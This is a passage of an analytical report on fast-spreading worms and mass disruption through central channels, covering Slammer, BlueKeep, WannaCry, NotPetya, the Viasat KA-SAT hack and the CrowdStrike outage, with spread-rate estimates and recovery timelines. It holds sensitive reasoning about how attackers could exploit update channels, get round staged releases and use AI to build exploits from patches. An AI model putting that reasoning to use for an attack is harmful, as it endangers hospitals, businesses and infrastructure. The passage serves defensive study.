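Other defences are working before the attack begins, so they don't have to react. Many keep the worm from reaching a vulnerable machine. A computer can close its ports, the numbered entrances for different kinds of traffic, so that it accepts no unexpected connections. Address translation, which lets the computers in a home or office share one public address, usually blocks unexpected connections from outside too. Segmentation divides an organisation's network into parts, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others.

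Automatic updates also shrink the vulnerable population if they arrive before the worm. Having fewer targets slows a worm that scans at random, but only a very large reduction slows it much. If owners had patched 90 percent of the 75,000 machines Slammer infected in advance, then under the simple model the worm would still have infected 90 percent of the remaining 7,500 in about 27 minutes.

The larger address space of IPv6 works better against random scanning. Suppose that 75,000 vulnerable machines were spread over 2^64 addresses, the size of a single standard IPv6 subnet. At 4,000 scans per second, one infected machine would need

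2^64/(4,000 × 75,000) ≈ 61 billion seconds,

or almost 2,000 years, to find its first victim. A target list gets round this, as does reading addresses from infected machines the way Morris's worm did. Machines that also have a public IPv4 address are as easy to find as before.

Memory protection makes an exploit fail after it has reached a vulnerable machine. Operating systems can refuse to run code from areas meant for data and place programs at unpredictable locations in memory. An exploit that guesses the wrong location often crashes the program instead of taking it over.

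Varied software can have a similar effect even if nobody planned it. Hacktron reports that a PHP2Shell exploit built for one target rarely works on another, because memory layout depends on the version of PHP, its extensions and the application using it. Attempts were widespread, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The confirmed victims included 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, perhaps because such products run nearly identical software. Hacktron also found that the best AI models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, which would help a patient attacker but not a worm that has to spread in minutes.

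An exploit may depend on many conditions, as Java4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software, shows. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it affects only certain versions on recent Intel and AMD server processors, and that each target needs its own setup. The faulty code is also used only after a server has run the routine about 10,000 times. Hackaday reports that another 2026 flaw, in the remote login program OpenSSH, in practice mainly affected machines running Alpine Linux. Other major versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were safe.

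Diversity helps a victim less if its important machines are all of the vulnerable kind. It also helps less if the attacker has several exploits, although each exploit adds work and another chance of failure.

### Why no later worm is known to have matched Slammer

These defences probably partly explain why no later worm has been as fast as Slammer, but it is hard to explain this way why no such worm exploited BlueKeep. BlueKeep was a flaw in the remote desktop feature of older Windows versions, which Sophos put at about 35 percent of Windows installations. It let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in or needing a user to do anything. Such flaws are often called "wormable". Microsoft released a patch in May 2019, but two weeks later nearly a million vulnerable machines were still connected directly to the Internet, according to Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems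 to prevent a worm* (2019).

A million vulnerable machines would have been enough for a worm to spread quickly. The random-scanning model predicts that it would infect 90 percent of them in under two hours at ten scans per second, or in about 11 minutes at 100 scans per second. Microsoft was confident that an exploit existed and feared that one infected machine could provide a way into a whole company network. However, the worm "never fully came", according to Patch Day Alert's *BlueKeep*.

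Closed ports and newer versions of Windows had shrunk the vulnerable population, but it was still more than ten times the size of Slammer's. The exploit may have been a bigger obstacle, because a worm needs one that works reliably on many differently configured machines without a person adjusting it. Slammer's flaw could also be exploited with a single packet, which had made fast scanning unusually easy.

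Attackers' motives probably matter as well. Paxson thought in 2005 that most people who wrote worms did it for fun or as a test, and he expected criminals and militaries to start using them next. At the time, criminals could rent out an infected computer to spammers for 3 to 10 cents a week. Someone paid by the week wants the infection to go unnoticed, which makes a fast worm a poor choice. Recent attacks fit this pattern. Hacktron reports that criminals used flaws in the media program Plex to install software that mines cryptocurrency or relays traffic, and both kinds earn more the longer they stay installed.

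Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributed, because the worms that attackers decided not to release cannot be observed. But a state that wanted to disable an opponent in one strike would care much less about staying hidden afterwards, so criminals' restraint is weak evidence about what a state could do. Flaws that a worm could use to spread are also still being found. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which studies software flaws, counted 55 such "wormable" flaws among Microsoft's fixes for October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026). Some were in services exposed mainly to an organisation's own network, and a wormable flaw does not necessarily have a reliable exploit.

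### Finding flaws and installing fixes

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Hackaday reports that Microsoft attributes the volume to AI.

Writing fixes for software flaws already takes longer than finding them. Through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to search for flaws. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, they found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some volunteers who maintain free software asked Anthropic to slow down.

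Later counts of the fixes differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records in November, 15 more than in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published three weeks later, reports that 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects had been patched, which is still only about one in eight. Part of the delay comes from checking the reports, some of which are wrong. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 because they were not vulnerabilities.

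Installing a finished patch adds weeks or months. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13,000 organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier. A Moody's report, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, puts the median at 87 days. But the security company Synack found that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Synack's figures come from its own customers, who are probably more careful than most.

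Organisations also say they patch faster than measurements suggest. In a survey covered by SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*, 9 percent said they fixed serious flaws within a day and another 74 percent within a week. Verizon found that even the best organisations fixed only 30 to 40 percent of known exploited flaws in the first week, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Moody's in February 2026, so neither includes any effect on installation times from AI tools released since then.

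Automatic updates can be much quicker when one company controls them. In October 2026, a researcher reported that someone could forge website certificates using badly generated keys. Chrome sent out a block within two hours and Mozilla in under three, Hackaday reports. At Code Red's growth rate, a worm starting from one machine would have infected fewer than 40 machines in two hours, so a block installed everywhere by then would have stopped it almost completely. The same block would have arrived almost two hours after Slammer finished spreading. The browser makers also had an easier job than most, because they only had to reject certain certificates, not write and test a repair.

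Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. The head of the security company Miggo told SC Media that one of its researchers, using an AI model, had turned an open-source patch into a working exploit in 60 minutes for about $10. At that speed, an attacker could have an exploit on the day the patch comes out, before most organisations have installed it.

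## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

Both large worm outbreaks of 2017 came long after a patch was available. WannaCry began on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June, and both used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows' file-sharing software. A group known as the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit after it was stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, the company released a patch on 14 March, a month before the theft became public.

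Owners of Windows machines therefore had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. By late June the exploit was public and notorious and a patch was available, so a single-use capability would have been worthless, yet the exploit was still worth using. However, NotPetya also had a second way to spread, which did most of the harm at one of its largest victims.

At a December briefing (White House, 2017), Homeland Security adviser Tom Bossert announced that the United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed. He cited technical links to earlier North Korean operations but kept some of the evidence secret. In February 2018, Britain and then the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility (Fortune, 2018).

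### WannaCry on 12 May

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Each copy looked for new victims at random internet addresses and could also spread through organisations' private networks.

The times below are in British Summer Time. They come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official account of the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and from *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), in which the researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, describes the day he stopped the worm.

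| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 am | Infected machines begin looking up an unregistered web domain named in the worm's code |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, report problems |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team learns of the attack |
| About 2:30 pm | Hutchins gets home from lunch, obtains a copy of the worm and soon registers the domain |
| 4:00 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
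| 6:23 pm | Hutchins, still unaware that he has stopped the worm, asks an employee to check its code |
| 6:45 pm | NHS England takes charge of the health service's response |

The National Audit Office says the outbreak ended in the evening. That is when people understood what had happened, but by Hutchins's account the domain was working before then.

The National Audit Office puts the number of computers affected by WannaCry at more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries, while MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives more than 300,000 in 150 countries. Some of the difference may come from computers infected after the domain went live. According to Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry*, the worm kept infecting computers that evening but no longer encrypted their data.

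The lower count allows a rough estimate of how fast WannaCry spread. Growing from one machine to 200,000 takes 17.6 doublings. If WannaCry reached that number when the domain went live, between five and a half and nine and a half hours after the first lookups, infections doubled every 19 to 32 minutes on average. Code Red doubled every 23 to 26 minutes. By this estimate, which depends on the assumption that the worm started on one machine, WannaCry spread about as fast as Code Red and far more slowly than Slammer.

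### The effect on English hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The worm locked machines at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption but not infection, though some did have a few infected devices. Many had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because nobody had told them what to do. Others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust, or disconnected from the network that links NHS sites.

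More trusts lost services through precautions and shared systems than through infection. As in 1988, disconnecting systems also made the response harder. National bodies could not email trusts that had switched off their mail, so staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead.

The worm also infected 595 general practices and 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment. The infected equipment was only 1 percent of the NHS total, but hospitals isolated other devices to protect them, and some hospitals could not send scan results to doctors. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled.

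Emergency care was disrupted less. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating emergency patients throughout the weekend, and the other five diverted some to other hospitals. Two hospitals were still diverting patients on Tuesday, and NHS England closed the incident a week after it began. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

All the infected organisations could have prevented the infection. Most of their infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. A properly managed firewall would have protected even unpatched machines. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

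Patching sped up once the danger was obvious. By Sunday evening, two days after the attack, 44 percent of general practices had applied the necessary patches.

### The accidental kill switch

WannaCry tried to contact one web domain before it did anything else. It shut down if the connection succeeded and encrypted the machine if it failed. Nobody had registered the domain, so at first the connection always failed.

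Hutchins registered the domain as part of his job. Malicious programs often contact a domain for instructions, and he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to count infected machines and warn their owners. TechCentral quotes him recalling that 5,000 or 6,000 machines were contacting this domain within a minute, and 200,000 within an hour.

Hutchins didn't realise at first that he had stopped the worm. An analyst at the security group Talos asked for his copy but could not get it to run, which puzzled them both. When Hutchins's employee read the code, he concluded that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Another researcher said the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm twice on a test machine, where it encrypted the files only when it could not reach the domain.

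WannaCry's creators probably did not intend to build an off switch. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every lookup whether or not the domain exists. Once the domain was registered, the check gave the same result on every infected machine as it would on one of those test systems, and the worm shut down.

Other evidence suggests that WannaCry was unfinished. Hutchins told Darknet Diaries that the code looked like work in progress that had escaped early. WannaCry's operators also had no way to tell which victims had paid.

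Defenders cannot count on attackers making such a mistake. Hutchins warned the next day that an attacker could simply remove the check. Recorded Future reports that a version without it was spreading that weekend, though this is based on private conversations with researchers. The fix also worked only while Hutchins's servers kept answering. They came close to their maximum load that afternoon because of an unrelated flood of traffic, and if they had failed, the worm would have started encrypting again. The fix did not recover files that were already locked.

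WannaCry's slow spread mattered just as much. Hutchins registered the domain more than five hours after the first lookups, which was still early enough to save many machines. Slammer would have finished spreading more than five hours before he registered it.

The timing may have helped the United States in particular, because it was only 9:30 a.m. in Washington when Hutchins got home. US officials had the major internet providers on the phone by mid-afternoon and issued a technical alert that night, but the domain was live before they did either. Bossert also credited American preparation, and admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky".

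### NotPetya's start inside company networks

NotPetya entered its victims' networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine use to send tax and other financial data to the government, so it did not have to get past their firewalls. The fullest public account comes from an insurance dispute over losses at the American drug company Merck. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey decided the dispute in Merck's favour in *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023).

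Before 14 April 2017, attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc and gained control of its source code and update system. They added a backdoor to the updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically, so it downloaded and installed the backdoor. The attackers could then send commands to the server and collect information from it through messages that looked like routine update checks. On 27 June they used this access to deliver NotPetya.

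The preparation took at least 74 days. It served the same purpose as a flash worm's target list, with the advantage that the attackers already controlled their first machines. An update system can deliver an attack to a great many computers at once, even without a worm to spread it further.

Once inside a network, NotPetya tried the EternalBlue exploit and also stole login credentials from infected machines to log in to others. With a valid administrator's login, it could spread even to machines patched against EternalBlue.

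The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed the patch for EternalBlue but was still hit by NotPetya, its technology chief, Adam Banks, told a conference covered in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019). The day before the attack, an administrator with control over the whole Windows network had logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc to take an inventory. The first credentials NotPetya stole there were this administrator's. Banks guessed that if Maersk had not given anyone permanent administrator rights, the attack would have affected 400 or 500 machines instead of 55,000.

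### Whole networks in minutes

At Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. If the number doubled steadily from one machine to 10,000, each doubling took about seven seconds, close to Slammer's doubling time across the whole internet.

Growth then slowed from an average of 111 infections per second for the first 10,000 to 48 per second for the next 10,000, though many vulnerable machines remained. Some of these may have been switched off or had slower connections, or the stolen credentials may not have worked on them.

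Banks says the program infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers at Maersk in seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect". Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that another Maersk manager, Andy Powell, said the network was crippled within seven minutes and most of the damage was done within an hour.

The Merck figures are probably more reliable, because they come from a court record that both sides had reason to check. The Maersk figures come from conference talks and are not all consistent. In a single talk, Banks said that NotPetya had infected 7,000 servers and that it had destroyed 3,500 of 6,200. Both companies' accounts still describe a network failing in minutes.

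The infection spread too fast for any human response to keep up. Staff at Maersk's operations centre noticed that offices due to start work were going quiet, and Banks decided to shut down the entire network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), which covered a later talk by Banks, the shutdown took six to eight hours, at least fifty times as long as the infection. When staff checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight were working.

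Maersk later installed a system that automatically disconnects any machine behaving suspiciously. When a related program called Bad Rabbit reached an employee's computer in Russia, it infected only that machine. Banks considered this good evidence for automatic defence, though he acknowledged the two attacks were not identical.

NotPetya did not spread as fast between companies as it did within them. It needed an M.E.Doc installation or some other connection to enter a network, so one firm could lose nearly everything while a competitor with no business in Ukraine was unaffected. Banks puts the number of affected companies at 7,000, a wide reach for one accounting program. Which firms were hit depended more on where they paid tax than on how important they were.

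### How Maersk recovered

Maersk's most serious loss was Active Directory, the Windows service that records an organisation's users and computers and controls who can log in. Companies keep copies of it on several servers so that one can replace another. All but one of Maersk's copies were online, so NotPetya could reach them.

A power cut lasting 48 hours in Lagos, Nigeria, had taken the local server offline before the attack. Staff removed its hard drive, and the company jet collected it. Banks estimates that this copy saved as much as four weeks. (Other retellings place the server in Ghana.)

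Maersk's mainframes, Linux servers and main data storage also survived, because NotPetya attacked Windows. The company could restore data from backups, although the index to those backups was on an infected machine. According to Banks, Microsoft found a way to break the encryption on the damaged computers, but only one machine at a time. Maersk chose to rebuild everything instead.

Published recovery times range from days to months, partly because they measure different things. Smith (2017), *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, takes the first figure from a company statement of 3 July. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the ten-day figure at a conference covered by CIO Dive. Deloitte, a consultancy that worked on the recovery, gives the five-week figure in *Delivering sustainable transformation*.

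| Stage of recovery | Time after the attack | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Key applications reopen | 6 days | Maersk's statement |
| Active Directory is working again | 9 days | Powell |
| Staff have reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | 10 days | Snabe |
| The company's technology is rebuilt | 5 weeks | Deloitte |
| The business is fully back online | 3 months | Banks |

Maersk's ships kept moving. Snabe said volume fell by 20 percent while the company was working almost without computers, and Banks said 95 percent of containers arrived on time. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Banks believes they agreed because the company had been open about the attack.

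Maersk borrowed engineers from firms that NotPetya had not touched. A company with allies, money and outside engineers can recover faster than one would expect from the damage to its computers. Those conditions might not hold in a war, when an attacker could hit the helpers too.

### The $10 billion estimate

Writers usually put NotPetya's total damage at over $10 billion. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) credits the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg, who attributed it in 2018 to a White House assessment. In its official statement in February 2018, the US government gave no figure more precise than billions of dollars, according to DW.

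Maersk's losses show how hard it is to calculate such a total. In August 2017 the company expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, mostly from business interruption, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. Banks later put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 put attack and recovery costs at $700 million, excluding any lost revenue. Depending on which figures one accepts, the attack cost Maersk between $200 million and more than $1 billion.

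Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. That claim and Maersk's early estimate add up to at least $1.6 billion, so a total of several billion is plausible. Ten billion is possible, but it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

An estimate of Ukraine's share of the damage doesn't confirm the figure. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If $1.6 billion of losses fell within the other 20 percent, the total would be at least $8 billion. But a security company can count infections much more easily than it can measure financial losses, and an infected computer at a small Ukrainian business costs far less than a stopped production line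 at Merck.

### Damage on the attacker's own side

NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia. The New Jersey court names the oil producer Rosneft, the steel and mining company Evraz and the bank Home Credit among the Russian victims. Russia cited its infected computers when it denied responsibility. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a program that spreads by itself through company networks does not stop at national borders, and the attackers may have misjudged how far it would spread or not cared.

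WannaCry was even less selective. Bossert said that it badly hit people in Russia and China, which both border North Korea. He attributed the pattern to the quality of each victim's defences rather than the attacker's intentions. The NSA's exploit also ended up harming American companies, including Merck.

An attacker planning a decisive cyberattack would have to account for the risk of a worm spreading beyond the target country. Checks meant to confine it can fail, and leaving them out risks damaging the attacker's own industry and drawing uninvolved countries into the conflict.

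It is also hard to identify a lasting gain from either attack. Bossert did not think North Korea had made much money, since payments stopped once people learned that paying did not unlock their computers. He concluded that North Korea aimed to cause havoc. WannaCry did cause a good deal of it, but mostly for hospitals, businesses and households that it hit by chance.

NotPetya had a clearer target than WannaCry. The US government called it part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, where most of the infections probably occurred. It did great damage in a single day, but businesses could rebuild, and the attack did not force Ukraine to give in to Russia. The best-documented losses were at an American drug maker and a Danish shipping line, which were connected to the conflict mainly because they filed taxes in Ukraine.

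## Viasat 2022 and CrowdStrike 2024: reaching many machines through one channel

NotPetya entered its victims' networks through M.E.Doc's updates and then spread from machine to machine as a worm. The 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite network and the accidental CrowdStrike outage in 2024 involved no worm. In both cases, a system that already managed many machines sent something harmful directly to them.

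### What a central channel already has

A central distribution channel is an update or management system through which one party can change many machines at once. The machines contact it regularly, so it has an accurate list of them, which a flash worm's author would have to compile in advance. They also accept its files and commands, and firewalls let the traffic through, so an attacker who controls the channel does not need an exploit that works on each machine.

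The channel also delivers files directly to every machine, without a flash worm's relays, so a machine that is switched off when the files go out doesn't stop the attack from reaching the others.

However, the channel reaches only the machines it manages. These belong to the product's customers, and the attacker can't add others.

### The attack on KA-SAT

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband in Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat took it over from Eutelsat in 2021, but a Eutelsat subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the network on the ground.

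On the evening of 23 February 2022, an intruder began trying to log in to a remote-access system that administrators used to reach a management centre in Turin, and got in after several failures. Viasat blamed a misconfiguration in that system in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). But in August 2023 its security chief, Mark Colaluca, told a conference that the company still did not know how the attackers had gained access. They had not used a zero-day or a default password, and Viasat had considered whether an insider was involved, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The attackers may therefore have disabled tens of thousands of modems without revealing a valuable exploit.

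Once inside, the attackers could see how many modems were online. A few hours later they reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems. Viasat had said in 2022 that it had no evidence of anyone using or compromising its normal update process, which could still be true if the attackers used that server outside the normal process. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attackers had used "the normal function of the management plane". They sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once that overwrote data the modems needed to connect to the network.

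Viasat noticed trouble at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, when modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic. Staff tried to force those modems offline, but others started sending the traffic instead. The number of connected modems fell gradually until about 04:15, and then large numbers across Europe disconnected within about 45 minutes.

According to Colaluca's figures in CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems on a network of 110,000 to 120,000, or between 33 and 41 percent. If nearly all of them failed in those 45 minutes, about 15 to 17 failed per second. NotPetya's first 10,000 infections at Merck came about seven times as fast. The attackers did not need that speed, because Viasat's staff had already been dealing with the flood for more than an hour and did not stop the commands.

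The attack damaged only one part of the network, which mainly served consumers. It disabled most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine, but these belonged to only several thousand customers. Most of the disabled modems were in other countries.

In May 2022 Western governments blamed Russia for the Viasat hack. The timing is consistent with this, although sources disagree about whether the hack or the invasion came first. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) puts the hack first, but a case study by Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) dates the first missile strikes to 02:00 UTC, an hour before Viasat saw the malicious traffic.

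### Replacing modems and reconnecting wind turbines

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but repairing the modems took much longer. Within 36 hours the company had established that the modems' memory had been overwritten, according to *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack*, the summary of a talk by Viasat. The hardware was undamaged, but most customers could not repair it themselves. Some modems recovered through updates sent over the satellite link. A factory reset could restore the others, but Viasat found it more efficient to replace many of them, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to its distributors. Rob Joyce of the NSA said the modems were "down and down hard" and had to go back to the factory, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022).

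The attackers also interfered with recovery. They sent Viasat's servers more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, which kept modems from reconnecting. After Viasat countered this, the attackers targeted particular modems to keep them offline. The requests continued for several weeks.

The wind turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts in Germany and neighbouring countries. The turbines kept producing power in automatic mode, according to Enercon's first statement, published by Evwind, although The Record describes them as malfunctioning. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

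Enercon had reconnected just over half of the turbines by 22 March, 26 days after the attack. By 19 April, 54 days after it, Enercon had reconnected more than 95 percent, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. The work slowed somewhat, from 677 wind farms in the first 26 days to 540 in the next 28. Technicians had to replace modems at the turbines or switch them to mobile networks, and Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* notes that many wind farms had no backup connection.

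### Conflicting accounts of the military effect

In 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that the Viasat hack had not affected coordination between Ukrainian forces, because they relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links as a backup. Earlier that year, in March, he had said that the hack caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", which many people took to mean that it had badly disrupted the army. Zetter's interview appears in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*.

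Critics accused Zhora of going back on his first statement. They also argued that landlines can't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links once Russia jammed their radios. Zetter checked her recording of the March press conference and found that Zhora had not specifically mentioned military communications. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told her that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phone networks had stayed up.

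The army used KA-SAT to some extent. Government contracts reviewed by Reuters show that the service had connected military and police units. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the hack worsened communications at the front. Kerttunen and colleagues judge that the hack had limited military significance, and report that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connections within two days. Ukraine also asked Elon Musk for help, and his satellite service, Starlink, provided a replacement.

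Zhora's second account is probably more accurate for the army as a whole, though some units may have lost an important link at a bad moment. The attackers disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine around the time of the invasion, but Ukraine's forces could still communicate.

### CrowdStrike: 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike is a security company whose program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

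CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small configuration files that specified what behaviour the program should look for. These files did not go through the same stages because they had to arrive quickly to be useful against new attacks.

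On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a Falcon configuration file containing 21 input fields, although the program expected 20. A bug in the company's checking software had let the file through. When Falcon tried to read the file, it reached outside its permitted memory and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Only Windows machines that were online during that time and had a recent version of Falcon could receive it.

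Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft had to estimate the number because it receives crash reports only from customers who choose to send them. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* says customers reported over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines that day.

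The average rate was about

8,500,000/(78 × 60) ≈ 1,800 machines per second.

Slammer infected about 75,000 machines in ten minutes, or 125 per second. The faulty file reached more than 100 times as many machines, at about 15 times the average speed. The channel may be even faster, but nobody has published how many machines crashed in the first few minutes.

The affected machines mattered more than their share of all Windows machines suggests. Microsoft attributes the broad economic and social effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with organisations that run critical services. A security product is likely to be on many of the machines an attacker would most want to disable, because owners most want to protect those machines.

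### How long recovery took

Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, though some stayed online long enough to download the corrected file. On the others, someone had to remove the bad file by hand, and machines with encrypted disks might need a recovery key first. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July.

| Case | Time since it began | Progress |
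|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | The company withdraws the file |
| | 6 days | More than 97 percent of Windows machines running Falcon are online |
| | 11 days | About 99 percent are online |
| Enercon | 26 days | Over 50 percent of turbines are reconnected |
| | 54 days | Over 95 percent are reconnected |
| Viasat | 34 days | The company has shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems |

CrowdStrike's percentages compare the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online with the number before the update. They include machines that never crashed, so they make the repair look more complete than it was. If half of the machines had crashed, 97 percent online would mean that 94 percent of the crashed ones were back, but only 70 percent would be back if a tenth had crashed. CrowdStrike's recovery reports do not give the total number of machines, so the share of crashed machines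 that were back online remains unknown. The 99 percent figure does suggest almost complete recovery, because the number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

Even on the company's figures, getting back to 97 percent took more than 100 times as long as the file was available.

### What a deliberate attack would change

The CrowdStrike outage accidentally showed how many machines one channel can disable and how fast their owners can repair them. The number of machines disabled is probably a better guide to what a deliberate attack would do than the repair time.

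CrowdStrike's file did not damage customers' data, and on most machines, deleting it was enough to get Windows running again. After an attack that wiped disks, owners would have to reinstall every machine and restore its data from backups, as Maersk did after NotPetya.

An attacker could also obstruct the repairs, as Viasat's attackers did for weeks. CrowdStrike kept control of its channel, so it could send a corrected file. A company that had lost control of its channel would first have to regain it, and customers would have good reason to distrust anything it sent afterwards. Viasat eventually moved the service to new infrastructure, and Colaluca said the company had rebuilt much of it from scratch over the previous six months.

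Customers also had a lot of help in 2024. CrowdStrike knew what it had changed and sent staff to assist them. Microsoft (2024) assigned more than 5,000 support engineers and published a recovery tool. Even so, criminals exploited the confusion by circulating a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software. In a deliberate attack, the vendor might not know at first what had happened, and the attacker might disable the companies that would otherwise help.

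An attacker could also have chosen an hour when more computers were on. The CrowdStrike file went out just after midnight on the US east coast, when many American office computers were probably off.

But the accident did not involve the hardest part of an attack, which is gaining control of the channel without anyone noticing. CrowdStrike's employees sent the file through a system they were authorised to use, so the outage provides no evidence about how likely an attacker would be to gain that control.

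### Staged releases and their limits

Since the outage, CrowdStrike has sent its configuration files to successively larger groups of machines, known as deployment rings, and has given customers more control over when they receive them. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in its antivirus programme must also release updates through rings and monitor the results. Since April 2025, antivirus makers have had to meet the programme's new requirements to keep the right to sign their Windows drivers.

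Releasing an update in stages can slow its spread from minutes to days. Suppose a company sends an update to 1 percent of 8.5 million machines, waits a day, sends it to 10 percent, waits another day and then sends it to the rest. An update that crashed machines immediately would affect about 85,000 before anyone stopped it. A harmful update that nobody noticed would still reach every machine, but in two days instead of 78 minutes.

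Staging updates protects only against harm that shows up in the early groups. An update that did nothing visible until a set date could pass through every stage, and M.E.Doc's customers ran its software with a backdoor in it for weeks before NotPetya arrived. An attacker might also bypass the stages. If Viasat's account is right, its attackers sent commands directly to the modems without using the normal update process, so staging updates would not have slowed them.

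Delays that customers control offer more protection if the attacker can't override them. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* suggests updating machines in groups, starting with the less valuable ones. But CrowdStrike runs its version of these controls in its own cloud, where an attacker with full access might be able to change them.

Staging also delays protection against new attacks. Microsoft updates its security product's detection rules several times a day and says it can't test them for weeks, as it does its monthly updates. It still releases them gradually, and it keeps them out of the kernel so that an error is less likely to crash the machine. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a similar change for other companies' antivirus programs. A private trial of that change began in June 2025.

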